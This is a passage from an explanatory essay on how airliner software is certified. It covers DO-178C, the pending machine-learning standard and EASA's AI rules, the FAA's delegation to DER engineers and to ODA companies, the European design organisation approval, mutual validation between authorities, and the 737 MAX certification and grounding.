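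The first European and American acceptance documents for DO-178C lasted four years. EASA, the FAA and industry associations on both sides of the Atlantic worked together for two years on the 2017 replacements, according to Aviation Today (2017). EASA said the result would help the authorities recognise each other's work on software. So besides approving the finished standard, the authorities negotiated with each other and with industry what acceptance would mean in practice.

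Older versions of DO-178 have stayed in use, much as older rules do in the certification basis of an altered aircraft. If the authority approved a program as "essential" under the 1982 version and accepted it at the time as suitable for Level B, the program remains acceptable for a new project at that level, provided its service history is satisfactory. A developer that changes the program must analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary verification. It may often do this under the version that originally applied, but then it cannot declare that the software satisfies DO-178C.

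### Machine learning and the missing standard

Aviation also has a current case in which established authorities lack a standard, namely software trained on example data. DO-178C expects a developer to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In a program that recognises runways in camera images, the code performs general-purpose arithmetic, and what the program recognises depends on millions of numerical values learned from example images. No engineer wrote any of those values to meet a requirement. Measuring which code the tests reached also helps little, because a single image may exercise nearly all of it.

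SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its contributors come from industry, authorities and universities. One of its two chairs works for Airbus and the other for Thales, an avionics manufacturer. The committee began by examining existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described what a new standard would need in order to bring machine learning into safety-critical systems. An agreed set of terms followed in December 2024.

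The standard, which will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has been delayed repeatedly. An older EUROCAE listing gave a target date of the end of 2025, a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) in August 2025 gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's public page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The title has also narrowed from products that implement "AI" to equipment that implements machine learning. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, are due in mid-2027. Once the standard is published, the authorities will still have to decide whether to accept it.

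EASA is writing its own requirements in parallel and published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In its notice, EASA describes the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

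Meanwhile, EASA has been extending its technical guidance, which classifies AI by how work is divided between human and machine. This scale is unrelated to the software levels of DO-178C. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 the two cooperate, and Level 3 is advanced automation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its concept paper for ten weeks of comment, adding Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Some of these applications could operate with the human user at a distance or absent.

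Developers are building products in the meantime. EASA picked ten finalists from 50 submissions for a competition at its September conference. One was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, and its maker says it leaves every decision to the pilot. Another helps engineers with certification paperwork.

The authorities have had full power over aircraft throughout the seven years since the committee began, so having an enforcer is evidently not enough to produce a standard quickly. It does affect who is held up by the delay. A company that wants to put a neural network in a critical flight system can still propose special conditions and its own means of compliance, but it has to persuade the authority first, and the aircraft cannot carry passengers until it does. Where no prior approval is required, companies can go ahead without a standard, and the delay affects only those waiting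 for one.

### Whether an authority was a precondition

This history bears differently on the three claims that "precondition" can cover.

The evidence suggests that the committees met partly because products needed an authority's approval. The rule on system failures dates from 1970, twelve years before the first DO-178. Manufacturers had to show that they complied with it while they were putting more software into aircraft, and the FAA had to judge whether they did, so both sides had a use for an agreed method. The machine learning committee started six years before EASA proposed any rules on the subject, which suggests that engineers will start on a standard without a draft regulation. But its members knew that their products would need approval, and authorities were among the contributors. Neither committee is an example of an industry writing a standard without expecting to answer to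 an authority.

Authorities supplied part of the standard's strictness, but industry practice on hidden failures weakens the claim that only an authority could make it demanding. The software levels follow the same classes of failure as the regulation, and both the FAA and EASA insist that an alternative be at least as good. Yet the FAA noted in 2024 that manufacturers were already establishing inspections for significant hidden failures as a matter of industry practice, though its regulations did not require them. A working group had recommended common requirements in May 2010. EASA adopted them in January 2020 and the FAA in August 2024, so for years the engineers' recommendations were stricter than what the American regulator enforced.

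In the consultation on the 2024 rule, almost all the organisations that commented wanted the FAA to match EASA's text more closely, because two sets of requirements would have meant showing compliance twice for the same design. This suggests that manufacturers mind duplicated work as well as strictness, and that a single demanding text that every authority accepts has some appeal for them. It does not prove that they would have written strict requirements on their own.

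The strongest argument for an authority is that it makes manufacturers comply. Following DO-178C at Level A is laborious, and a competitor that skipped the work could finish sooner and spend less. The type certificate removes that temptation for every manufacturer, because none can sell an airliner to an airline without one. Manufacturers also follow the standard partly because several authorities accept it, and anyone using a different method would have to persuade each of them.

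We cannot tell from airliners how many companies would follow DO-178C without a certificate at stake, because no airliner maker has had that choice. Manufacturers do sometimes exceed the rules, as with the voluntary inspections for hidden failures. But an authority could already refuse those manufacturers' designs for any unsafe feature, even one that no specific rule covered, so their behaviour is weak evidence about companies that face no such refusal.

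## Engineers and companies that make findings for the FAA

The FAA can refuse a type certificate, but it does not employ enough engineers to examine everything in an airliner. People who work for the manufacturers make most of the findings that a design complies with the rules. For decades the FAA mainly chose these people one at a time. In 2005 it adopted a rule under which it authorises a company, and the company chooses them.

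### The designated engineering representative

The FAA's legal authority to delegate comes from section 44702 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*. Subsection (d) lets the head of the FAA delegate to "a qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate. The head of the FAA can rescind a delegation.

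An engineer who holds such a delegation is a designated engineering representative (DER). Section 183.29 of the FAA's regulations lists the fields in which the agency may appoint DERs, including structures, engines, and systems and equipment. According to the FAA's web page *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, a DER must have an engineering degree or its equivalent, as well as technical knowledge and experience. Each DER answers to an FAA managing specialist in the same discipline. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) describes appointment as a privilege, so even a qualified applicant has no right to it.

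A company DER may approve data only for their employer and loses the appointment when they leave the company. A consultant DER may work for any client. One person can hold both appointments, but the FAA recommends that the employer know about it. The FAA employs neither kind of DER. The manufacturer pays the company DER's salary, and consultants work for the clients whose data they approve.

Some DERs may approve data, while others may only recommend that someone else approve it. A DER who recommends approval must still reach the same conclusion about compliance as one who approves. The FAA gives recommend-only authority, for two years at most, to engineers who have little experience of working with the agency. It also uses this authority where it wants to make the final decision itself, for example on plans for noise tests.

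The DER records each finding on Form 8110-3, which serves only as a statement of compliance. A DER can approve technical data only with this form, so a signature on a company drawing or letter has no official effect. This approval covers the data that describes or supports a design, but the FAA approves the design itself by issuing the type certificate.

While making findings, a DER represents the FAA and must follow the same procedures as an FAA engineer. However, a DER does not have an official's legal protection, and the FAA warns DERs that ordinary liability law applies to them. The FAA also forbids anyone to pressure a DER into approving data that does not comply or that the DER has not had time to review. DERs must report any such pressure, and employers must give company DERs enough independence to do the work.

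### One software finding, from the plan to the form

The manufacturer might employ a DER to approve the software evidence for the elevator computers whose program the safety assessment assigned to Level A. This engineer would probably hold an appointment in systems and equipment, because section 183.29 does not list software as a field.

An appointed DER still needs the FAA's permission to work on the project. The manufacturer proposes in its certification plan who should approve each part of the evidence. The FAA's project office then decides how involved to be and what the DER may do.

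The software team next writes its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, and the DER checks whether the planned work would meet the DO-178C objectives for Level A. The DER must consult the FAA if the team wants to depart from the agency's guidance or if the guidance is unclear, because DERs may not interpret regulations. If the team wants to use an unproven technology, the manufacturer must first ask the FAA whether delegation is appropriate.

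As the work proceeds, the DER examines the requirements, test results and reviews. Other experienced engineers may help, but the DER is responsible for everything they check. The FAA may also authorise the DER to witness tests on its behalf.

If the tests never reach a block of code and the team cannot say which requirement it serves, the DER can withhold approval until the team explains the code or removes it. If they cannot agree, the DER can decline to make the finding and ask the FAA to make it. The DER must then explain why in writing, but may not use Form 8110-3, which is only for findings.

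If the evidence is satisfactory, the DER signs the form. The FAA tells DERs not to sign until all the supporting data is available, understood and identified on the form. The DER lists each document with its title and revision or date, and each regulation section with its amendment level. The DER must be this precise because test results for one version of a program may not hold for the next. The form then goes to the FAA, and the company keeps a copy with the data.

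There is no official procedure for withdrawing a form. If the DER discovers a mistake during the project, they must work with the manufacturer and the FAA to resolve it. If they discover it after the FAA has issued the certificate, they must report it to the office that manages the certificate, which tells the manufacturer.

The finding does not cover the choice of Level A, which may fall to another DER or to the FAA.

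### What the FAA keeps for itself

The FAA never delegates certain decisions to an individual DER:

- setting the certification basis, including special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety
- interpreting the regulations or approving a departure from FAA policy
- issuing a type certificate
- deciding that a condition is unsafe, and issuing an airworthiness directive to correct it

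The FAA decides case by case whether to delegate most other tasks. Earlier editions of the handbook listed the work in each field that the agency usually reserved for itself. By 2017 the FAA could delegate those tasks too, depending on the risk posed by the task, the DER and the project. It still usually approves plans for testing new techniques and materials itself.

The FAA also chooses how closely to check what a DER has approved. According to a draft of the next edition of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook*, its review can range from a cursory look to a complete evaluation, and the FAA may take into account its confidence in the manufacturer and the DER. The DER, however, must review all the pertinent data. If the FAA decides not to examine a finding, the DER may therefore be the only person acting for the government who has read all the evidence for it.

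The FAA defends this discretion partly by citing a 1984 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Varig Airlines*. A fire had killed 124 people on a Boeing 707 that the FAA had certified although its design did not meet the applicable standards. The Court held that the government was not liable, because the FAA had discretion over how much of a manufacturer's data to review. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, objects that the case was about who pays damages. The FAA still has a statutory duty to find that a design complies before it issues a certificate. These points can both be true, because the FAA may lawfully rely on someone else's review while remaining responsible for the finding.

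### Why the FAA relies on the industry's engineers

The FAA delegates partly because it is short of staff. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of DERs overseen by the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330%, while the number of FAA certification staff rose by 31%. The ratio of DERs to staff rose from about 3:1 to 11:1, and it exceeded 30:1 in some of the sections that handled the most complex systems.

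These figures come from *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of the DER system by the sociologist John Downer (2009). Downer argues that hiring more officials would not solve the problem. Engineers learn much of what they know about a technology by working on it, and they cannot write all of it down. DERs typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and hold key technical posts on the aircraft they assess. An official who visits occasionally lacks that familiarity, however capable they are.

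Downer's example is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude, where they meet most birds. Critics wanted the higher speed, but the FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because the fan blade would cut it into slices that put less stress on the blade's weakest point. A pilots' union doubted this. The right speed depends on how a particular blade bends and breaks, which is open to dispute, and speed is only one parameter of one test on one part of the aircraft. The regulations cannot settle every such question in advance, so someone who knows the part has to judge.

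Downer also cites an internal FAA review from 1989. It concluded that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or verify compliance. The FAA delegated less work in less innovative fields such as structures.

On this account, the FAA works around the problem by judging people. It may be unable to tell whether an analysis of a flight computer is sound, but it can find out whether the engineer who vouches for it is competent, honest and respected by colleagues. Officials learn this by dealing with engineers every day. Downer calls the result "second-order" regulation. The public cannot assess the experts and has reason to doubt those on the manufacturer's payroll, so it relies on a public body to say which experts deserve trust.

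Under DO-178C, the FAA judges a program largely by how carefully people built it. It delegates most of that judging to engineers and companies, so it also has to judge those engineers and companies.

The evidence for Downer's argument shows that FAA staff often did not understand the systems they certified, but not that they were incapable of understanding them. The FAA had identified 23 technical fields in which it needed its own senior specialists, but it authorised 11 positions and filled only eight. This seems to reflect a shortage of money or recruits at least as much as a limit on what a regulator can know.

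Downer also sees a drawback to the arrangement. Officials who present certification as an objective measurement of the aircraft hide how much depends on trust, and so keep the public out of a debate about whom to trust. In a later paper comparing airliners with nuclear reactors, Downer argues that aviation engineers achieve reliability in ways that are highly specific to their field. This is a reason for caution about copying the arrangement elsewhere.

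### The conflict of interest

The obvious objection is that a DER has a conflict of interest. The manufacturer pays the engineer, wants the certificate soon and may depend on the aircraft for its survival, but the FAA expects the engineer to report problems that would delay certification. Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith complained in a 1994 book on airline safety that the FAA believed in an "honor system". Economists and lawyers call the wider danger regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that regulates it, often because the agency depends on the industry for information.

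Defenders reply that in aviation the manufacturer and the regulator both want safe aircraft. Crashes are public, kill customers, and can ruin a design's reputation. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had a series of notorious accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Airlines cancelled options to buy more, few bought its successor, and the company eventually merged with Boeing. The National Academy of Sciences relied on this argument in its 1980 examination of the DER system, as did the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, in 2004.

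Downer finds the reply credible but incomplete. If a manufacturer's interest in safety were enough, certification would be unnecessary. An engineer who helped build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge. A company that sincerely wants to avoid crashes can still underrate a particular risk when a deadline is close, because missing the deadline costs money immediately and for certain, while a design flaw may cost nothing for years, or ever.

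Most of the bodies that examined the conflict of interest concluded that there was no practical alternative to delegation. A government organisation with the same knowledge would have to duplicate the manufacturers' engineering departments. If so, whether the FAA should delegate matters less than what gives the delegated engineer a reason to be strict.

Under the DER system, part of the reason was that the FAA controlled the appointment. It usually renewed appointments each year, and no DER had a right to renewal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a former Boeing engineer who told *The Seattle Times* that DERs knew they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA did not always act quickly. In one case, it became concerned about a DER's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001. Still, the company could not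 remove the threat of losing the appointment, and an honest engineer could point to that threat when a manager was impatient.

### The organization designation authorization

The FAA had also delegated to whole companies for limited purposes since the 1950s, beginning with makers of small aircraft. It later added separate programmes for major alterations and major repairs. In 1993 it asked an industry working group to design a single system. The group's recommendations led to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004), which proposed giving companies more functions, standardising those functions and letting more kinds of company apply. The FAA issued the final rule in October 2005, and companies with older delegations had three years from November 2006 to move to the new system.

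An organization designation authorization (ODA) from the FAA lets a company perform certification functions on the agency's behalf. *Organization Designation Authorization*, subpart D of Part 183 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers functions from engineering and manufacturing to operations and maintenance. The FAA may let selected organizations issue type certificates, which it never lets an individual DER do.

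To apply, a company must describe the functions it wants to perform, its structure and the proposed unit's place within it, and submit a procedures manual. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of Organization Designation Authorizations* (2012), the FAA may grant the authorisation if the company qualifies and there is a need to delegate the function. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese, a company must have sufficient facilities, resources, staff and experience of FAA requirements.

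The company becomes the ODA holder. Its ODA unit does the FAA's work, and the unit's engineers and inspectors are called unit members. Boeing's unit members were known as authorized representatives when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. *ODA Unit personnel*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every unit to have at least one qualified administrator.

The arrangement depends on the manual, which sets out who will make findings and how. The 2011 version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manual to describe each position in the unit and the knowledge and experience it requires. The manual must also say how the company trains and appoints members, what records it keeps and how it communicates with the FAA about running the delegation. An FAA team approves the procedures, reviews the unit's work and can limit its authority. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization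 Procedures* (2025) contains the current instructions for those teams.

The FAA recognised the conflict of interest when it proposed the rule. It required the holder to audit itself and to ensure that nobody interfered with unit members. The unit's administration was to be independent of the departments whose work the unit reviewed.

### What changed for the engineer and the FAA

An engineer who moved from a DER appointment to an ODA unit might keep the same employer and specialty, but their relationship with the FAA changed considerably. The table compares a company DER with a member of a large, experienced ODA unit, such as Boeing's, before Congress changed the rules in 2020.

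| | Company DER | ODA unit member before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the engineer | The FAA | The company, under procedures that the FAA had approved |
| Who judged the engineer's competence | An FAA specialist in the same discipline | The company's ODA unit |
| Where the engineer took a question or concern | Directly to the FAA specialist | Usually to managers and advisers inside the company |
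| What the FAA mainly supervised | The individual's findings | The company's procedures and the unit's performance |

The change in appointments removed a check on who could make findings. In 2011 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, warned that a company could appoint unit members with inadequate qualifications or a record of poor work, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

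The change in reporting was meant to reduce the many enquiries FAA specialists had been receiving from individual engineers, since a company adviser could answer the simple ones and combine the rest. But a worried engineer now had to convince colleagues before the FAA heard anything. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's unit members could contact the FAA's oversight office only on technical matters, to understand a documented method of compliance. Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that Boeing required unit members to get permission first.

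As a result, the FAA's specialists talked regularly with named engineers under the DER system and received forms those engineers had signed, while with an ODA the FAA saw the manual, audit results and whatever parts of a project it had kept for itself. It could still ask for any data it wanted, but officials often learn what is worth asking about through informal conversation.

If Downer is right that the FAA cannot judge the technology and relies on knowing the engineers, this loss looks serious. Under ODA, the FAA no longer chooses the engineers or regularly talks to them, so it has to judge the company that judges them. The same reasoning can also support ODA. In 1998 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, said the FAA would improve safety more by examining manufacturers' design teams and processes than by looking for problems in specific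 designs. An official might learn more about a company from how it selects, trains and listens to its engineers than from individual forms. That depends on the FAA examining those things well, and on the company not being able to satisfy it with good paperwork.

### The scale of delegation and the case for ODA

By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The inspector general calculated the figure from FAA data, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites it as a sign of how much the FAA had delegated.

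It is less clear that ODA was responsible. In 1993, twelve years before the ODA rule, the GAO concluded that the FAA was delegating between 90% and 95% of regulatory activities to DERs. The two estimates may not count the same things, and neither distinguishes a routine drawing from the safety analysis of a flight control system. But they suggest that ODA changed how the FAA supervised delegated work more than how much it delegated. Supervisors also became fewer relative to the people they oversaw. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it.

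The case for ODA starts from this scarcity. FAA engineers have less time for unfamiliar designs if they spend their days supervising the individuals who approve familiar ones. In 2004, the union that represents FAA engineers objected that supervising "systems" would mean less technical oversight. The FAA replied that the new approach would increase safety by freeing its staff for more critical work.

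Manufacturers also had a legitimate interest in speed. A finished aircraft earns nothing while it waits for an official to read a routine report, and the delay makes nobody safer. In 2012 an advisory committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and industry representatives argued that fuller use of delegation would let the FAA oversee safety more effectively while reducing "the time, burden, and cost impact on industry". The committee wanted applicants to take full responsibility for compliance while the FAA set the requirements and checked the applicants' systems. A second committee that year recommended delegating projects completely unless there were valid reasons not to.

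The safety record also supported their case. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had a single passenger fatality while making more than ten million flights a year. But most of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before ODA, and the record also reflects better training, maintenance and air traffic control. It is evidence that decades of heavy delegation were compatible with very safe flying, but only weak evidence about the form delegation took after 2005.

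The argument about freeing staff depends on what the FAA did with the time it saved. From 2016, the agency and the industry used a scorecard to measure the success of ODA. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation found that two of the scorecard's aims were to reduce FAA involvement in the steps that determined a project's schedule and to lower, each year, the share of non-compliances found by the FAA rather than reported by the company. That share falls if the company becomes more candid, as the scorecard's designers presumably wanted, but also if the FAA checks less thoroughly.

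### Warnings before 2018

The first serious warning came in January 2013, when lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, one of which caught fire after landing in Boston. The FAA grounded the 787, which did not carry passengers again for three and a half months.

The FAA had foreseen the general danger and, in a special condition for the 787, required a battery design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Boston fire, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had missed the omission. Boeing's unit members and the FAA's engineers had not shared key assumptions with each other. Nobody ran a test that would have shown whether the battery met the special condition.

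Both sides failed, so the case does not prove that the FAA would have caught the problem if it had delegated less, but testimony from Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, suggests that it might have. Collins told the Senate committee that a colleague at the agency had warned managers before certification that the battery could cause an uncontrolled fire without a fireproof enclosure. After the grounding, the FAA required a steel box that vented outside the aircraft, which Collins said was what the colleague had proposed. If Collins is right, managers failed to act on a warning from someone at the FAA who understood the technology well enough to see the danger. That counts against the strongest version of Downer's argument.

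In October 2015 the inspector general published an audit of how the FAA oversaw ODA holders. The audit found that the agency had no comprehensive process for determining how many staff this oversight required. FAA inspectors and engineers were supposed to concentrate on the greatest risks, but they lacked the guidance, tools and data analysis to do so. They often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of problems that could lead to the loss of a critical system. These findings undermined the central promise of ODA, which was that the FAA would use its limited staff where they mattered most.

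Two months later, the FAA and Boeing announced a settlement of two civil enforcement cases and 11 other investigations. Most concerned failures to correct known problems, prevent them from recurring or promptly report them to the FAA. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement in the next five years. Many of the cases were about manufacturing, including misshapen fasteners and tools left inside aircraft, and are weak evidence of how unit members judged designs.

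Under the one term that directly concerned the ODA, the two most senior people in Boeing's programme promised that they "will not advocate" for the company. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the investigations had found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. The FAA had included independence in its plans for ODA in 2004, but in 2015 it had to obtain a separate promise of independence from Boeing, the largest holder.

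In February 2017, three unions representing FAA engineers, safety specialists and other staff formally dissented from a planned reorganisation of the agency's certification service. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and that the office overseeing Boeing already put most of its effort into meeting the company's certification needs.

The unions objected mainly to the FAA's plan to check less while a design was under review and audit more afterwards. They argued that an audit months or years later was unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that by then many aircraft with that feature might be carrying passengers and the design would cost far more to correct. They added that expecting a company under heavy financial pressure to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature".

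The unions had an interest in the outcome, since they were defending their members' work. They criticised the FAA for lacking data to support its plan, though they had little data of their own to show that more checking by FAA engineers would prevent accidents. But their argument did not depend on accident statistics. An FAA engineer who sees a design early provides a second, independent chance to notice a flaw before anyone flies on it, and the FAA was proposing to give up many of those chances. The FAA certified the 737 MAX the following month and carried out the reorganisation in July.

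## The European system and recognition between authorities

EASA also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but it does not appoint them as its representatives. It approves a company's whole design department, including the company's system for checking its own work. The engineers verify the design on the company's behalf, and the company then declares to EASA that the design complies.

### Design organisation approval

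EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* contains the EU rules for design organisation approval (DOA) and the agency's guidance on them. An organisation that meets the requirements is entitled to a DOA, whereas the FAA treats appointment as a DER as a privilege. The organisation must make one manager, the head of the design organisation, accountable for its design management system and describe that system in a handbook.

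If a European manufacturer were developing the Level A elevator software, its evidence would go through these steps:

1. The software team produces the test results and other documents that show compliance.
2. A *compliance verification engineer* checks and signs each document. This engineer may work alongside the people who prepared the data but must not have created it. The company normally nominates one such engineer for each subject.
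3. The company's office of airworthiness confirms that the documents are complete and releases them. This office also deals with EASA, and asks the agency to decide when the meaning of a requirement is in doubt.
4. The head of the design organisation signs a declaration of compliance for the design. The signature also confirms that the company followed its handbook.

An *independent monitoring function* checks whether this system works. Its staff must not take part in the activities they audit or answer to the managers of those activities. But they report to the company's management, and a large company may give the job to its existing quality department.

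EASA looks at the knowledge and experience of each senior manager but does not ask for individual statements about the compliance verification engineers. The company only has to show that it has a sound system for selecting, training and authorising them. In this respect a DOA is more like an ODA than the DER system.

A company with a DOA can also approve minor changes and repairs itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* extended this privilege to certain major changes of limited novelty, partly to reduce paperwork. To qualify, a company must have performed well on similar changes in which EASA took part.

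### How EASA chooses what to check

For a new airliner, EASA has to decide which of the applicant's demonstrations to verify itself. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* includes the procedure for setting this "level of involvement". The applicant divides its certification programme into groups of related tests, analyses and documents, and proposes how closely EASA should check each group. EASA then makes its own decision.

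EASA begins by estimating how likely a group of compliance demonstrations is to contain an unnoticed non-compliance. The estimate depends on novelty, complexity and the company's record. A technology counts as novel if it is new to the company, even if competitors have used it for years. A demonstration may be complex because it depends on subjective judgement, or because a small change in the assumptions could alter the result. EASA assesses the company's record from its audits and the company's earlier projects, and shares its ratings with the company.

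The other consideration is criticality. A group is critical if, for example, it concerns a function whose failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if it appreciably affects the pilots' displays, controls, alerts or procedures. The table combines EASA's two scoring grids, with the risk class for a critical group first and the class for a non-critical group in brackets.

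| Company's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| Medium | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 4 (3) |
| Low or unknown | 3 (2) | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |

EASA verifies nothing in Class 1. It typically reviews a small portion of the data in Class 2 and a large amount in Class 3, where it also attends some tests. In Class 4, it also interprets test results in detail and attends many more tests.

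The elevator computers are critical, and EASA gives safety assessments of this kind as an example of complexity. A highly rated company that had built similar computers would be in Class 2, or in Class 3 if it adopted a new architecture. A newcomer would be in Class 4 with or without the new architecture.

Under these grids, a company with a high rating never reaches Class 4. EASA may also leave a simple, familiar demonstration unchecked, even if a mistake in it could destroy the aircraft. EASA can change the class if it records its reasons, and it can ask to see any compliance data, whatever the class. It is always involved in some matters, including the parts of the flight manual that need its approval and the use of flight or simulator tests to classify failures that affect how the aircraft handles.

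The procedure gives officials a written reason for reviewing some areas and not others, which the FAA's inspectors lacked when the inspector general audited them in 2015. But it starts from the applicant's description of the design. A company that regards a new function as a small extension of an old one will propose little EASA involvement, and EASA has to learn enough about the function to disagree. EASA (2024) has updated its more detailed criteria for these decisions.

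### Who acts for whom

A compliance verification engineer may check the same kind of test report as a DER or an ODA unit member, but always represents the company, not the authority.

In the US, DERs are personally subject to ordinary liability law for what they do on the FAA's behalf. In Europe, the head of the design organisation signs for the company, and EASA can limit, suspend or revoke the company's approval if it fails to meet its obligations. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer, but EASA would probably hesitate to revoke the approval of a company with thousands of aircraft in service.

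The authorities also see different material. The FAA gets signed forms from its DERs, but mostly procedures and audits from an ODA. EASA sees the company's declaration, the evidence EASA has chosen to verify, and the company's record over several projects.

The European arrangement makes the conflict of interest more explicit, because no employee has to represent the regulator against their own employer. But the engineer who checks a document has no separate duty to the authority, and if a manager presses that engineer to sign, the internal monitors who might object work for the same company. Both systems therefore depend on the authority noticing when a company's internal checks have become a formality.

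### What validation checks and what it takes on trust

No authority can approve an airliner for the whole world. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, obliges countries to recognise the airworthiness certificates of visiting foreign aircraft if the certificates were issued under requirements that meet international minimum standards. However, a country does not have to approve a foreign design for its own airlines. Countries handle these approvals through bilateral agreements, under which one authority *validates* another's approval by issuing its own certificate while relying on the other authority for much of the work.

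FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* set out the arrangement between the United States and the EU. Each authority recognises the other's system as a whole, so EASA accepts the FAA's use of designees and the FAA accepts EASA's use of approved design organisations. A design approval can take one of three routes:

| Route | Typical case | What the second authority does |
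|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A minor design change | Nothing; the first authority's approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | A major change that raises no new issue but requires a new certificate | Checks that the application is complete and issues the certificate within 15 working days |
| Technical validation | A new airliner, or a significant change to one | Reviews selected subjects, then relies on the first authority's statement that the design complies |

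Even in a technical validation, the second authority may review only subjects that meet agreed criteria, such as new technology, a new special condition or a subject on its published list of safety concerns. It sets its own certification basis, learns about the design and writes a work plan listing the subjects it will review. If the plan goes beyond these criteria, the first authority is supposed to challenge it. The second authority needs a justification and a manager's approval to read a test report. For every subject not in the plan, the first authority finds compliance on behalf of both.

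The second authority must also accept the first one's decision about which route applies. If it has doubts, it can raise them in a later audit, but it has to process the application in the meantime. The procedures require both authorities to record the hours they spend on technical validations, so they can measure whether their involvement is falling.

There are good reasons for these limits. A full second certification would take up scarce specialists' time on questions that competent people had already answered, and an authority could use it to obstruct its own manufacturers' foreign competitors. But the limits assume that the first authority knows what is new and important about the design.

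### The 737 MAX in Europe

That assumption failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012, and both approved the aircraft in March 2017. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the European team concentrated on the main new features it knew about, including the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately pointed out to EASA that MCAS was new or critical.

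EASA approved the aircraft with problems even in areas it had chosen to examine, so poor information does not explain everything it missed. Its team had looked at how pilots would manage unreliable airspeed readings and at how the wiring rules were applied. After the crashes, simulator sessions showed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. The review also found that wiring to the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved, did not meet the separation rules.

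In September 2017, six months after approving the MAX, the two authorities agreed to rely on each other even more. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) reported that their revised procedures extended automatic acceptance to all repair designs and removed the last restrictions on accepting approved equipment.

After a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. When an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, other authorities did not wait for the FAA:

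- **11 March:** China became the first country to ground the aircraft.
- **12 March:** EASA grounded it, and many countries closed their airspace to it. By the next morning Britain and Australia had also broken with the FAA, which still saw no safety issue, as Fortune (2019) reported.
- **13 March:** Canada banned the aircraft, followed shortly afterwards by the United States.
- **18 March:** All 387 aircraft were on the ground, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since*.

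Canada's transport minister had said after the crash that he would fly on a MAX without hesitation. Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* records that he cited new data when he changed his mind. The FAA also acted on new evidence that the two accidents were similar. The other authorities judged that two crashes of a new type in under five months were reason enough to ground the fleet, though the FAA's defenders can say that an authority should have evidence first. We cannot know whether the FAA would have acted on 13 March if it had been the only authority deciding.

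### EASA's conditions for the aircraft's return

In 2019 EASA took part in the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members met in person for four weeks and spent two weeks studying Boeing's compliance documents. The FAA did not ask the panel to advise on the aircraft's return to service. EASA conducted a separate review for that purpose, with about 20 experts over roughly 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

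EASA extended its review from MCAS to the whole flight control system and related functions such as the autopilot. Its pilots found that some failures had different effects in the simulator than Boeing's documents described. EASA examined hazard assessments for six systems and found no potential unsafe conditions, but questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. It concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing developed MCAS were not an isolated case.

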